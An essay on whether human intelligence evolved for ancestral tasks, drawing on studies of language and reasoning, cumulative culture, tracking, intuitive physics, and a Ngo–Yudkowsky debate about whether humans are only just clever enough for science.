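Logic is a harder test for Fedorenko's view than driving or arithmetic because logical arguments closely resemble sentences. In *Evidence from formal logical reasoning*, Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026) studied logic using three kinds of problem, with brain scans of 29 healthy adults and tests of two people with severe aphasia.

In the first, people had to discover a rule that changes one list of numbers into another. For example, if 5, 7 becomes 7, 5, 7, the rule might be to copy either the last number or the second number to the front. A longer list can show which rule is right, because copying the last number turns 8, 4, 2 into 2, 8, 4, 2, while copying the second turns it into 4, 8, 4, 2. People in the scanner had eight attempts at each rule. The researchers then told them the rule and asked them to apply it to two more lists, to compare brain activity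 when people were discovering a rule with activity when they were only using one.

In the second kind of problem, a syllogism, people judged whether a conclusion followed from two statements. One of the easier ones began, "If the block is large, then it is not yellow. The block is large." It follows that the block isn't yellow. In the harder ones, the second statement might be that the block is yellow, and people had to reason backwards to conclude that it isn't large. Half the syllogisms used made-up words, as in "If the tep is ag". In the third kind, people looked at four geometric patterns and picked the one that didn't belong.

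The table shows how much more the language network responded to the first condition in each comparison than to the second, as a percentage change in signal:

| Task | People scanned | Comparison | Difference in response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 29 | Sentences and lists of made-up words | 1.55 |
| List rules | 17 | Discovering and applying a rule | 0.26 |
| Syllogisms | 23 | Harder and easier arguments | −0.04 |
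| Patterns | 17 | Harder and easier patterns | 0.15 |

The differences for syllogisms and patterns were small enough to be chance. Discovering the list rules produced a statistically reliable response, but only about a sixth as large as the response to sentences. Both the list rules and the patterns strongly activated the multiple-demand network, a set of areas that many kinds of difficult tasks activate. The harder syllogisms instead activated other frontal and parietal areas, so even logical reasoning does not seem to depend on a single general system.

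The syllogism result doesn't settle whether the language network helps with reasoning. The network responded strongly to both the easier and the harder arguments, about as strongly as to ordinary sentences. Kean and colleagues explain this by noting that people had to read the arguments before they could reason about them. That is plausible, but if the network also contributed equally to reasoning about both kinds, subtracting one response from the other would hide its contribution.

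The patients are therefore important, because they show what people can do when the network is badly damaged. Both men, whom the researchers call S.A. and G.S., had such trouble with grammar that they could not reliably tell who splashed whom in "The diver splashed the dolphin". These are their scores on the reasoning tasks:

| Patient | Age | List rules solved | Missing patterns found |
|---|---|---|---|
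| S.A. | 78 | 19 of 25 | 25 of 30 |
| G.S. | 50 | 39 of 40 | 26 of 30 |

On the list rules, neither man differed significantly from a comparison group of 40 people without brain damage. On the pattern task, a standard test in which people choose the piece that completes a set, S.A. scored 2.3 standard deviations above the average for his age and G.S. 1.8 above, so both did better than about 95% of their peers. The patients could even use gestures or sketches to explain the rules they had found, according to Michalowski's *Separating logic and language*, an article from MIT, where much of the research took place.

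Two patients are enough to refute the claim that all abstract reasoning requires working language. The result also counts against Carruthers's view that people use grammar for thoughts that don't belong to any one faculty. Rules for rearranging lists belong to no obvious ancestral faculty, and G.S. found 39 of them with hardly any grammar. Neither patient attempted the syllogisms, because syllogisms involve sentences. The evidence on purely deductive reasoning therefore comes only from the scans.

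Kean and colleagues say that their results come from mature brains and don't show whether children need language to learn to reason. S.A. and G.S. had both used language for decades before their injuries. If language had helped build their reasoning abilities in childhood, those abilities might have survived without it.

### Growing up without number words

The acquisition claim needs evidence from people who never had much language. Some deaf children with hearing parents grow up in this situation, because they can't hear speech and nobody around them signs. Many communicate with their families through gestures they invent, which researchers call homesign.

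In 2011 Elizabet Spaepen, with Spelke and others, reported on four adult homesigners in Nicaragua. They had jobs, used money and lived among people who count, but they had never learned a conventional language and had no counting system. When they used their fingers to show how many things they had seen, they often held up the wrong number for sets of more than three, although it was usually close. They made similar mistakes when matching the number of objects they were shown, which required no communication. Unschooled hearing adults in Nicaragua did not have this difficulty.

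The homesigners' mistakes are what one would expect from people relying on the approximate number sense. Living in a society that uses prices and exact quantities was not enough to take them beyond it. This is good evidence for the acquisition claim, but with only four people, it is hard to rule out other effects of their isolation.

The homesigners lacked both a full language and a counting list, so it is unclear which of the two mattered. Research on the Pirahã, an Amazonian people whose language has grammar but no words for exact numbers, suggests that it was mainly the list. In 2008 Michael Frank, Fedorenko, Gibson and a colleague found that Pirahã speakers could match large sets exactly when the objects were in view, but made mistakes when they had to remember how many there were. On this evidence, number words are a tool for keeping track of exact amounts. Notches on a stick, which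 aren't language, might help people keep track too.

Late exposure to language has also affected people's understanding of other minds. Deaf people in Nicaragua began to develop a new sign language when schools brought them together in the late 1970s. The first children to use it had few signs for thinking or believing, and later children expanded it. Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas reported in 2009 that adults from the first group generally failed a test of false belief that used very little language. Over the next two years, those who learned more signs for mental states also improved on the test. They already had decades of social experience, so the new signs probably contributed to the improvement.

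In a related study, Twyman and colleagues tested both groups of signers in the room with one coloured wall. The first group did worse than the second but still chose the correct corner 67.5% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing. The first group also did worse on a spatial task that didn't involve losing their bearings, so their difficulties seem to have been broader than an inability to combine shape with colour.

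Fedorenko and colleagues doubt that children need language to develop complex thought. They point out that people who grow up with little language can still learn mathematics, reason about relations and understand chains of causes, although some of these abilities develop late. This refutes the idea that people without early language can't think abstractly. It is consistent with the homesigner results, because being able to learn mathematics is different from working out exact numbers on one's own. Wright drew much the same distinction in his reply to Wallace.

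Studies of much younger children are inconclusive. Some researchers have found that infants who can't yet talk can reason that if an object isn't one of two things, it must be the other. Others have found that children as old as two and a half fail simple problems of this kind. They may fail because they don't have enough language, or because they can't yet keep track of everything in the experiment.

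### Is silent speech good for anything?

Some researchers still hold that language is for thinking. In *Language Is a "Quite Useless" Tool*, a reply to Fedorenko and colleagues, Watumull (2024) argues that it is a mistake to ask what language is for. He says that language, like art, has no purpose, although people can use it to communicate. He also holds that the function of language is to create thoughts rather than express them, and that people use it mainly to communicate with themselves.

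The patients with aphasia show that how often people talk to themselves is weak evidence of whether they need to. If language were the main source of new thoughts, G.S., who has so little of it, should have struggled to come up with new rules, but he found almost all of them. Some thoughts may still start out as sentences, and Kean and colleagues acknowledge that the language network might contribute too briefly for their scans to detect.

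*Internalizing communication* (2003), another reply to Carruthers, offers a compromise in which words are "a tool we think with" but not a medium we think in. A shopper who repeats "eggs, milk, string" on the way to the shop is using words to support her memory, but a written list or three knots in a handkerchief could do the same. The compromise explains why silent speech is so common and often helpful, and why people can still reason without it. It also fits the finding that young children talk to themselves more when a task is difficult, and that those who talk to themselves most tend to be more successful.

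Neural networks that learn mainly from text can reason, which shows that a learner can pick up a great deal of reasoning from language. It does not show that people reason in language.

### A code for other people

If adults can reason without language, its main use may be to let people share what they know. Fedorenko and colleagues support this claim with evidence from how languages are built. For example, common words tend to be short, which saves speakers effort. Languages also tend to keep related words close together, as with "five" and "apples" in "Lana ate five apples", which makes sentences easier to say and understand.

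The linguist Noam Chomsky has argued that ambiguity shows language was not designed for communication, because a system designed for that purpose should not have words with several meanings. Fedorenko and colleagues reply that ambiguity is useful when the listener can work out the meaning from context. It lets speakers reuse short words, whereas a language without ambiguity would need a huge vocabulary and long sentences even for simple messages. Ambiguity would be odd in a medium of thought, since someone who thinks about going to the bank normally knows which kind of bank she means.

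These arguments show that languages suit communication, but not that they are useful only for communication, since easy sentences would also help someone who talks to herself. The stronger evidence for the transmission claim is that adults who lose language keep so much of their reasoning. The homesigners do not count against the claim, because they lacked something that other people in Nicaragua had learned from one another.

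How language could explain the reach of human intelligence depends on whether it combines ideas or mainly passes on knowledge. On Carruthers's account, learning to speak gives each person a new way of combining ideas, so one isolated speaker should be able to think in ways that no ape can. If language mainly passes on knowledge, that speaker would gain much less from it, with nobody to learn from. Varley's patient could manage his family's finances without sentences, but he was using money and arithmetic that other people had invented.

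## Cumulative culture: whether the reach belongs to individuals or to populations

*The cultural niche* (Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, 2011) argues that nobody is clever enough to work out alone how to live as a forager in even one habitat. If so, individual ingenuity of the kind Pinker describes can't explain how foragers came to live in nearly every habitat. The paper credits cumulative culture, which is knowledge that people pass on and improve over generations until no individual could have invented it alone. For example, very few people who can do long division could have invented it, and the same may be true of making a warm coat. On this view, Wallace's comparison of a forager's brain with a philosopher's was misplaced, because most of the difference between the two people lay in what others had taught the philosopher.

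### Winter on King William Island

King William Island, in Arctic Canada, has no trees, and its winter months average between −25 and −35 °C. The Inuit there made parkas from caribou skins taken in autumn, when the fur was the right thickness. They sewed their clothes with needles that made holes narrower than the thread, and heated their snow houses with stone lamps that burned seal fat. They had to make their bows from driftwood, horn and antler, which are weaker under tension than under compression. Bending a bow stretches the side facing away from the archer, so they reinforced that side with a lashed web of sinew.

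In 1846 ice trapped two British ships near King William Island in the Canadian Arctic. Their commander, Sir John Franklin, was an experienced Arctic explorer, and the crew had an extensive library and had set out with three years' food. When the food ran short they left on foot, and all of them died. The Netsilik, an Inuit people, had lived in the area for almost a thousand years. The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the island from 1903. He learned from the Netsilik how to make skin clothing, hunt seals and manage dog sleds, and his crew survived to complete the first voyage through the Northwest Passage.

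Boyd and colleagues treat this as a natural experiment, but it is confounded. Franklin's men had scurvy and perhaps lead poisoning, and a group of more than a hundred would have been hard to feed by hunting, whatever they knew.

The Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland are a better test. In the 1820s an epidemic apparently killed many of their older people, and the survivors followed custom and buried the dead with their belongings. For about forty years afterwards they had no kayaks, bows or fishing spears, and they built snow houses without the long entrances that keep heat in. They remembered that such tools existed, and they needed them, since their numbers were falling. But they couldn't work out how to make them until Inuit from Baffin Island arrived in about 1862 and showed them, after which their population grew.

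### How copying adds up

Boyd and colleagues describe models in which copying saves people the trouble of working things out but leaves the population no better off. Suppose a technique that suits current conditions yields 10 units of food, and working it out alone uses up 2, so people who do so net 8. The first few imitators copy them without using up the 2 units and net almost 10, so imitation spreads. Before long, imitators are mostly copying other imitators, and some of what they copy is out of date because the game has moved or the climate has changed. Imitation keeps spreading until only 80% of copied techniques still work, at which point imitators also net 8 and everyone is as well off as if nobody had copied.

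Culture makes a population more capable only if copying leads to better techniques, which requires people to copy faithfully, even when they don't understand the steps. When an adult opens a puzzle box and adds some pointless steps, children copy those too, while chimpanzees mostly leave them out. But leaving out steps that seem pointless can be dangerous. Bitter manioc, a root crop, contains cyanide, and people make it edible by extensive soaking and toasting. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture* points out that amounts of cyanide too small to taste can do serious harm in the long term. A cook who dropped a step might therefore notice nothing wrong for years.

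Someone who copies a good bow also starts where earlier bowmakers stopped. A small random change to its width or taper has a roughly even chance of improving it, unless the bow is already perfect, but a large one will usually make it worse. Fifty improvements of 2% each would make a bow about 2.7 times as powerful, even if no bowmaker found more than one.

People then have to copy the better bows, which they can do without knowing why they are better. A boy whose uncle's bow shoots further might copy its thickness, its taper and the way his uncle plaits the sinew, even though only the plaiting matters. Copying the other features does little harm. If he takes the plaiting from his uncle and the shape from another good archer, his bow may be better than either of theirs, although he has invented nothing.

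Population size matters too, because improvements are rare and knowledge is easy to lose. Suppose each learner has a 1% chance of making a better bow than anyone has made before. With ten learners, the chance that at least one succeeds is just under 10%, and with 500 it is over 99%. A small group can also lose a craft when the few people who know it die. The Tasmanians' toolkit slowly became simpler after the sea cut them off from mainland Australia.

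Laboratory experiments support this. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, a review of such experiments, reports that culture accumulates more in larger groups and in groups that are only partly connected. Partial connection probably helps because separate groups try different things before they compare results. Hunter-gatherers live in much this way, often moving between camps and living alongside people who aren't their relatives (Migliano and Vinicius, 2022, *The origins of human cumulative culture*).

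### Toddlers and apes

All this depends on people being good at learning from one another, and perhaps that is the main way in which a young child differs from an ape. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, gave the same set of tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The physical tasks included tracking hidden rewards, comparing amounts and using tools. The social tasks included copying a solution, understanding gestures and working out what somebody was trying to do. These are the percentages of correct responses:

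| Tasks | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All physical tasks** | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Reaching a reward with a stick | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| Finding a reward from the noise it makes | 85% | 61% | 56% |
| **All social tasks** | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Copying a solution | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Communication | 72% | 57% | 55% |
| Following gaze and understanding intentions | 65% | 40% | 36% |

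Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans have evolved special social skills for absorbing the culture around them. The children were ahead on the social tasks but not on the physical ones, where they should also have been ahead if humans were simply more intelligent.

The social score depends heavily on the copying task, which had only three trials. Without it, the gap between children and chimpanzees shrinks from 38 percentage points to 20. Their physical scores were equal overall, but the children did much better on some physical tasks and much worse on others. Herrmann and colleagues allow that the human speciality might be understanding unseen causes in general, including other people's thoughts, because the children were better at several tasks that involved hidden causes.

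The children's age matters as well. *Differences in the Early Cognitive Development of Children and Great Apes* (Wobber, 2014) compared 48 children aged two to four with 42 chimpanzees and bonobos of the same ages. The two groups were about level on physical tasks at two, but by four the children were ahead and the apes had not improved. The children may have pulled ahead because they use their social skills to learn about everything else, or because a larger general capacity takes a few years to develop.

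Critics think the tests favoured the children. In the Los Angeles Times' *‘Cultural intelligence’ gives toddlers advantage over chimps*, the primatologist Frans de Waal noted that the toddlers, unlike the apes, were dealing with members of their own species. Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2017), in *The mismeasure of ape social cognition*, add that the apes were in cages, were up to 21 years old, and had far less experience of human gestures. In an earlier pointing study by other researchers, the two apes raised in human surroundings did about as well as the children.

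The same apes in the same cages did about as well as the children on the physical tasks, so a general disadvantage can't explain the results. Losing their mothers probably doesn't explain them either. *Psychological Health of Orphan Bonobos and Chimpanzees in African Sanctuaries* found no difference on social tasks between 14 orphans and 14 apes whose mothers had raised them. Inexperience with people is a more serious problem, because it would mainly affect the social tasks.

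Apes may also learn better from each other than from humans. *Faithful replication of foraging techniques along cultural transmission chains* (Horner, Whiten and colleagues, 2006) found that chimpanzees could accurately pass on ways of getting food from one to the next, so a score of 10% for copying a human probably understates their ability. *Brokering peace in the ape (culture) wars* (Kalan and Tennie, 2026) reports that researchers now largely agree that apes have their own cultures. Boyd and colleagues accept that some animals have traditions, but say these consist of things an individual could learn alone, or a handful of such things combined.

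### Inheriting ways of thinking

If apes raised among people understand pointing better, children's social skills may also owe a lot to their upbringing. In *Précis of Cognitive Gadgets*, the psychologist Cecilia Heyes (2019) takes this idea much further. She argues that culture gives people some of the mechanisms they think with, as well as things to think about. She calls these mechanisms cognitive gadgets. Reading is the clearest example, since lessons build the mechanism for it.

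Heyes thinks that imitation, language and the understanding of other minds have similar origins. On her account, genes supply only a "starter kit". It includes a friendlier temperament than other apes have, an early interest in faces and voices, and greater powers of learning, memory and self-control.

Heyes argues that babies learn to imitate, although the ability seems inborn because a baby who copies a smile can't see her own face to know which movement matches. She learns the connection when adults copy her expressions, when she sees herself in mirrors, and when she plays games in which everyone moves together. With enough practice, seeing a movement prompts her to make it. A large study that tested newborns on eleven gestures found no sign that they imitated any of them. Training can also create imitation in adults. They don't usually copy robots, but after briefly making the same movements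 as a robot, they copied it as readily as they copied people.

Heyes's best evidence on how people come to understand other minds comes from the first Nicaraguan signers, who had few signs for mental states and did worse on false-belief tests than signers about ten years younger. If people learned about minds by examining their own thoughts or watching others, the older signers should have done better.

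Del Giudice (2019), in *Cognitive gadgets: A provocative but flawed manifesto*, accuses Heyes of choosing evidence selectively. She cited a study of two-year-old twins to show that genes don't affect how well children imitate. But in that study, genes accounted for an estimated 30% of the differences between the children, and in another the estimate was 45%. These estimates remove one of Heyes's arguments, but they don't show that imitation is inborn. As Del Giudice himself says, genes also account for 40% to 50% of the differences in people's interest in chess and aptitude for it, and chess is clearly a cultural invention.

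Findings from infants and apes are harder for Heyes to explain. In some experiments, their eye movements suggest that they expect people to act on false beliefs, even though neither can talk. Heyes replies that a simpler process might be responsible, such as one that responds to colours and movements.

Del Giudice also suggests a middle position, in which a mechanism develops to a basic level with little help but needs years of learning to work fully. For example, babies are born preferring sweet tastes to bitter ones, and then learn to like the food of their own culture. The Nicaraguan evidence fits this position at least as well as it fits Heyes's theory, because it shows that conversation improves people's understanding of minds, but not that it creates that understanding.

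Even if Heyes is right about only a few gadgets, it is hard to separate what individuals can do from what their population can do. *The cultural evolution of teaching* applies her idea to teaching, a skill children may assemble from older abilities such as noticing how a beginner's performance differs from an expert's. When a population gets better at teaching, its members learn everything else faster.

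### Who makes the improvements?

If each learner's chance of improving a bow were zero instead of 1%, 500 learners would do no better than ten. An individual has to make each improvement, so culture can multiply individual ingenuity but can't replace it. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture* defends the cultural view but gives individual learning and creativity a key role. It adds that fairly weak intelligence is enough if many people apply it for generations.

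People also have to be able to learn what others have discovered. Culture explains why calculus exists for a forager's grandchildren to learn, but not why they can learn it and chimpanzees can't. Boyd and colleagues accept that no amount of effort will turn a chimpanzee into a human. Heyes's starter kit includes greater powers of learning and memory, so even her theory relies on something like the general capacity that Cantlon and Piantadosi describe.

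Still, each improvement may take very little ingenuity. Hunters in West Greenland used to paddle hard towards their prey and then throw a harpoon over the bow. When they acquired guns, the kayak veered off course before they could aim. In 1824 a prominent hunter, Jens Reimer, tried trailing a line behind his kayak, which didn't help, and then fixed a wooden plate to the stern in imitation of a ship's rudder. It was noisy and tended to come loose. Younger hunters copied it anyway, but badly, and hid their rudders below the waterline out of embarrassment. There the plates kept the kayaks steady enough for shooting, and over the next fifty years hunters refined them into a keel.

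The crucial step came by luck, but Reimer had to see what was wrong and borrow an idea from ships, and the younger hunters had to notice that their botched copies worked.

Researchers have tested in the laboratory how far people can improve a device without understanding how it works. *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* describes a task in which people move weights along the four spokes of a wheel to make it roll down a track as fast as possible. They work in chains of five, each receiving the previous person's results. Moving the weights towards the hub helps the wheel gather speed, but people don't need to know this to copy a fast wheel. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs* reports that performance can improve along such chains without accurate understanding, because copying successful solutions is enough.

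Other results give understanding a larger role. *Negative observational learning might play a limited role in the cultural evolution of technology* notes that a second study with the same method found that understanding did lead to more improvement. In *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture*, people who had never made a basket planned and built one, and people working alone got better over several attempts. The experimenters attributed much of this success to reasoning about cause and effect. These findings are compatible, since luck and copying can be enough for some improvements while understanding speeds up others. The wheel is also an unusually favourable case for luck, because people can tell within moments whether a change has helped, whereas someone who experiments with manioc may wait years to find out.

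Copying without understanding works least well when conditions change, which is also when people face tasks unlike those of their ancestors. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* argues that people often need to know why a technique works before they can adapt it to new materials or a new purpose. An archer who knows that the sinew on his bow is there because antler is weak under tension can look for another strong fibre when he runs out of sinew. If he had only copied the lashing, he would have to rely on someone finding a substitute by accident.

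## Doing science: could it have been predicted from ancestral tasks?

Louis Liebenberg, a South African tracker and writer, thinks tracking is already science. On hard ground, a tracker has to work out from a few marks what the animal did, decide where it probably went, and go there to look. He can't copy an earlier answer the way an archer can copy a good bow without understanding it, because no two animals leave the same trail. If Liebenberg is right, Wallace's puzzle largely disappears, because foragers needed the same kind of intelligence that physicists use.

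### Reading a trail

Hunters need to track an animal even after they have shot it, because an arrow seldom kills at once, as Carruthers explains in *The roots of scientific reasoning* (2002). The !Xõ of the Kalahari use a poison that takes between 6 and 48 hours to work, so they may follow a wounded antelope for days. In persistence hunting, people chase an animal through the midday heat until it collapses. Most prey can sprint out of sight and will recover unless the hunters quickly find them again.

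Liebenberg left university, where he had been studying physics and mathematics, to do his own research on tracking, and spent long periods with Kalahari hunters. In *Tracking Science* (2013), he describes how !Nam!kabe Molote, a !Xõ master tracker, followed a lone wildebeest:

| What !Nam!kabe saw | What he concluded |
|---|---|
| Trampled ground | The animal had slept there |
| Tracks leading away from that spot | It had left early that morning |
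| A straight course | It was heading somewhere in particular |
| Prints the same animal had made on several different days | This was its feeding ground |

By then it was about midday, when a wildebeest is likely to rest out of the sun, so !Nam!kabe expected to find it in the shade close by. He quietly followed the freshest prints and saw it under a tree. If the prints had led off across open country, he would have had to revise that expectation.

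Liebenberg calls this speculative tracking. In systematic tracking, a hunter goes from one sign to the next and relies on what he has seen before, such as the usual shape of a porcupine's footprint. In speculative tracking, he guesses the animal's route, leaves the trail, and looks further ahead for signs that would confirm the guess. Liebenberg considers only speculative tracking to be creative science. It explains visible marks by events that nobody saw, much as physicists explain the tracks in a detector by particles they can't see.

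Such guesses can also lead to new knowledge. Near Cape Town, Liebenberg found the tracks of a caracal, a wild cat, that had pounced to the left, then twisted and leapt to the right. He thought it had been chasing a mouse, but there were no mouse tracks. The prints from the second leap were also deep, although the cat had landed only a short distance away. The next morning he realised that it must have jumped almost straight up to catch a bird, which caracals can do, although he had not known it.

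Liebenberg's reasoning is good, but it is poor evidence about foragers because he had studied physics and the philosophy of science. The hunters' own corrections are better evidence. When !Nam!kabe disturbed a lioness near the camp, he wanted to see whether she had left a kill he could take. Her tracks showed she had not, and he concluded she was stalking the hunters. Tracks found the next day showed that she had circled downwind in the night, approached the camp and turned back.

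Carruthers doesn't count tracking as a science, because trackers want to eat a particular animal, whereas scientists want to understand how things work in general. But he thinks that the reasoning is much the same. Both groups imagine causes they can't observe, ask which would best explain the evidence, and argue about it with colleagues. He lists four ingredients, which he thinks people may have had for about 100,000 years:

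1. Intuitive theories of objects, living things and minds, and perhaps a number sense.
2. Language, which combines what these theories provide.
3. Imagination, which supplies new hypotheses.
4. A sense of what makes one explanation better than another.

Carruthers thinks most of what science still needed was external, such as leisure, printing, instruments and free debate. People also had to start seeking general knowledge for its own sake and to believe that experiments were a good way to test theories.

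Carruthers's second ingredient depends on the claim that language joins ideas together. Later experiments have weakened that claim, but his account would still hold if people combined ideas in some other way. He argues that the fourth ingredient must be largely innate because nobody teaches it. Boys practise by following insects and lizards, and they hear hunters' stories around the fire, but they could not understand the stories without already having some idea of what counts as a good explanation. This suggests that children start with some such ability, but practice could supply the rest. He also says he found no direct evidence that trackers prefer simpler explanations, although he strongly expects that they do.

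Mathematics is a bigger problem, and Carruthers concedes that it might make a scientist's mind fundamentally different from a forager's. In *The Origin of Science* (2021), Liebenberg instead claims that tracking requires the same abilities as modern physics, and therefore the same abilities as mathematics, since mathematicians also guess and test. But nothing in his examples resembles a long calculation or a proof. The astronomer Johannes Kepler gave up a theory of Mars's orbit because its predictions were wrong by eight minutes of arc, about a quarter of the apparent width of the Moon. At a distance of one kilometre, the same error would put a tracker about two metres from his wildebeest, which is close enough to find it.

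### Against common sense

In *The Unnatural Nature of Science*, the biologist Lewis Wolpert (2013) argues that if an idea fits common sense, it is almost certainly wrong as science. For example, the Earth doesn't feel as if it is moving, though it is. Many people are also surprised that a bullet fired horizontally hits the ground at the same time as one dropped from the same height.

In *Why Religion Is Natural, and Science Is Not*, the philosopher Robert McCauley (2012) argues that science is unnatural in two ways. It contradicts the intuitive theories that children everywhere have by age six or seven, and these theories keep operating in adults who have learned the science. It also requires reasoning that people do badly without training, such as reasoning about probability.

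Pinker notes that people's untaught ideas about motion resemble the medieval theory of impetus, in which a moving object carries an internal push that gradually runs out. In Newton's physics, a moving object needs no such push and continues in a straight line at the same speed unless a force acts on it.

McCloskey, Caramazza and Green (1980), in *Curvilinear motion in the absence of external forces*, asked university students to draw the paths of moving objects. The correct answer to each of these problems was a straight line, and The Christian Science Monitor's *Naive physics* reported how many students drew a curve:

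| Problem | Students who drew a curve |
|---|---|
| A ball leaves a C-shaped tube | 33% |
| A ball leaves a spiral tube | 51% |
| A ball on a string comes loose while someone is whirling it | 30% |

Some of the students said that the tube gave the ball a curving momentum that would eventually wear off. McCloskey and colleagues reported that over half of the students, including many who had taken physics courses, showed serious misconceptions. The research greatly influenced teaching. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, educators still see their main task as finding and replacing wrong intuitions.

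People may understand motion better than their drawings suggest. Croom and Firestone (2024), in *Tangled Physics*, describe earlier experiments with a weight cut loose from a swinging pendulum. People made striking errors when they drew its path, but were much more accurate when they moved a cup to catch it. Hunters need to anticipate motion in this practical way more than they need to draw it, whereas physicists need to be able to say what the weight will do and why.

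But realistic tasks don't always help. *Grounding Intuitive Physics in Perceptual Experience*, a 2023 review, describes an experiment in which people walked with a ball and tried to drop it on a target. About half let go of the ball directly above the target, so it landed too far ahead.

Croom and Firestone showed 49 people photographs of four simple knots, two at a time, and asked which of each pair was stronger. The reef knot is many times stronger than the grief knot, which may come apart on its own, but people's choices did not follow the true order at all. Other groups also failed with videos and diagrams, even though people could see how the knots differed. Sailors know which knots to trust because other sailors taught them. Humans have tied knots since prehistoric times, so the age of a task doesn't guarantee good intuitions about it.

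These results are compatible with much of what Carruthers says. He is mainly interested in how people choose between explanations, while the experiments on motion are about the beliefs people start with. Liebenberg's solution to the caracal puzzle combined a cat, a bird and a jump, all of which were familiar. Newton's physics required people to give up the idea that motion needs a push, and no amount of skill at choosing between explanations that all assume a push would have led them to do that.

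People can overcome their intuitions partly because others help them. McCauley thinks that scientific institutions make up for the weaknesses of individual scientists. Carruthers also thinks other people matter, and points out that even Galileo and Newton wrote to other investigators while developing their theories. If both are right, foragers could have gone 100,000 years without doing any physics even though they had nearly all the mental abilities that science requires.

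### Only just clever enough?

In late 2021, the AI researchers Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated how far human abilities extend, as part of a discussion mainly about forecasting AI. Yudkowsky argued that the abilities needed to invent aqueducts generalise extremely widely, so humans did not have to evolve special features for science. He also thought that humans had only just enough of these abilities.

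Ngo asked how much slower science would be if everyone's IQ were 30 points lower. Yudkowsky answered that science might never get much beyond its present point. Ngo thought it would be a surprising coincidence if humans were that close to the limit. Yudkowsky replied that "humanity is exactly the species that finds it barely possible to do science". He said that if less intelligence had been enough, less intelligent beings would already have developed the internet and be having the same conversation.

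This is a good reply to the charge of coincidence. When a slowly rising river first spills over a dam, it is no surprise that the water is only just higher than the dam. The argument works as long as a species starts doing science before its intelligence rises much past the level required. A delay of 100,000 years is only 5% of the two million years since *Homo erectus* appeared. If intelligence rose steadily throughout that time, humans would have passed the threshold by just 5% of the total rise.

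However, IQ, like g, compares people with one another, not with other species, so a twentieth of the rise since *Homo erectus* might correspond to 3 IQ points or to 60. We therefore can't use the threshold argument to predict what would happen if everyone lost 30 points.

As a rough calculation, suppose that founding a new science takes an IQ of 145, which about one person in 740 has. If everyone lost 30 points, only about one in 3.5 million would reach that level, assuming that scores follow a bell curve even at the extremes. In 1650, when the world had roughly 500 million people, the number of potential founders would have fallen from 675,000 to about 140. Most of them would have been farmers who couldn't read, and few would ever have met. Science would have developed far more slowly, but a population of eight billion would still include about 2,300 potential founders, so the claim that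 science would never have developed is harder to defend.

A more basic weakness of the threshold argument is that it treats intelligence as the only thing earlier species lacked. *Homo erectus* also had no writing, cities or schools, so its failure to do science doesn't show that it couldn't have learned some. Similarly, foragers 50,000 years ago had no physics, but that doesn't show that their children couldn't have learned it. Even if humans are the first species that could develop science without a teacher, they may have far more intelligence than they need to learn it.

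Ngo suggested that humans find civilisation, rather than science, barely possible. He pointed out that people can make better spears and ploughs by tinkering, but nobody would discover relativity that way. Yudkowsky agreed that there must be only a narrow gap between a species just able to develop agriculture and one just able to develop computers.

The historical record supports him on how widely the abilities extend. Only about ninety generations separate Rome's first aqueduct from Einstein's theory of relativity, so Einstein's brain was much like the Romans', though he could also draw on two thousand years of other people's mathematics.

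Yudkowsky was less convincing about engineering. He said steam engines did not work until people had the mathematics of heat. Wolpert says the steam engine owed almost nothing to science, which is closer to the truth. Thomas Newcomen's engine was pumping water out of a mine in 1712, more than a century before Sadi Carnot published the first general theory of such engines.

Ngo's other objection was that "domain-specific heuristics and instincts get you a long way". Evolution could produce a creature that beat the mathematician John von Neumann at football, art or music by giving it features specific to those activities. Ngo also suggested that science may take so much deliberate effort because evolution has done little to adapt people to it. In sport, by contrast, deliberate thought is more like a coach, and players rely mostly on their trained intuitions.

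The experiments on motion fit this suggestion, since physics students have to work against their intuitions. But Ngo is considering how much better a mind designed for science could be, while Yudkowsky is considering how far a mind can get without such a design. Humans may be poor scientists compared with what evolution could have produced and still be good enough to discover relativity.

### A visitor 100,000 years ago

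An intelligent visitor to Earth 100,000 years ago might have understood natural selection without knowing what would happen next. She would have seen people who hunted large animals, controlled fire and talked. They collected seashells and red ochre, apparently because they liked the look of them. They had no farms or writing, and the earliest known evidence of the bow dates from almost 30,000 years later. Their stone tools had changed very slowly. Elsewhere she would have found Neanderthals, whose brains were just as large.

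What she predicts will depend on how she thinks their minds work:

| Her theory | What she would expect | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Specialised faculties | Skill at old problems and poor performance on new ones | Well for untaught physics, badly for trained physicists |
| General capacity | New skills of many kinds, wherever memory and reasoning help | Well, but she can't tell how much capacity science needs |
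| Reuse of old faculties | Success with subjects whose structure resembles space, force or social life | Well for simple mechanics, less well for quantum theory |
| Language | Rapid sharing of knowledge and open argument about it | Well, but it applies equally to gossip and myth |
| Cumulative culture | Gradually improving tools, especially in large populations | Well for technology, but she has no particular reason to expect science |

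Someone who believed that the mind consists of specialised faculties would have made the clearest prediction, that people could not do science, and would have been the most wrong. She could save the theory by adding, as Cosmides and Tooby do, that people combine their faculties in new ways, but to predict science she would then need to know which combinations would work.

Someone predicting from ancestral tasks who thought general capacity was what mattered would be right to expect people to master unfamiliar problems. But if she judged capacity by brain size, she would have to predict the same of the Neanderthals, who died out without doing any science that we know of. She might say afterwards that they were unlucky, which could be true, but the same explanation could excuse almost any failed prediction.

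To predict reuse, she would have to know how people think as well as what they do. If she discovered metaphorical abstraction, Pinker's term for applying ideas of space and force to other subjects, she could predict that people would explain the sky in terms of pushes and paths. She might even foresee the theory of impetus. But everyday analogies fail completely in subatomic physics, as Wolpert says. Physicists rely on mathematics there, and she would have seen very little that resembled mathematics.

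Language and culture would give her reason to expect that knowledge would spread and build up, but not that people would use it to seek general laws. She would also expect progress to remain extremely slow, as it had been with stone tools. She could do better if she realised that larger, better-connected populations improve their tools faster, but she would still have to foresee farming, cities and writing. Even then, she might predict cathedrals and steam engines but not a theory of heat.

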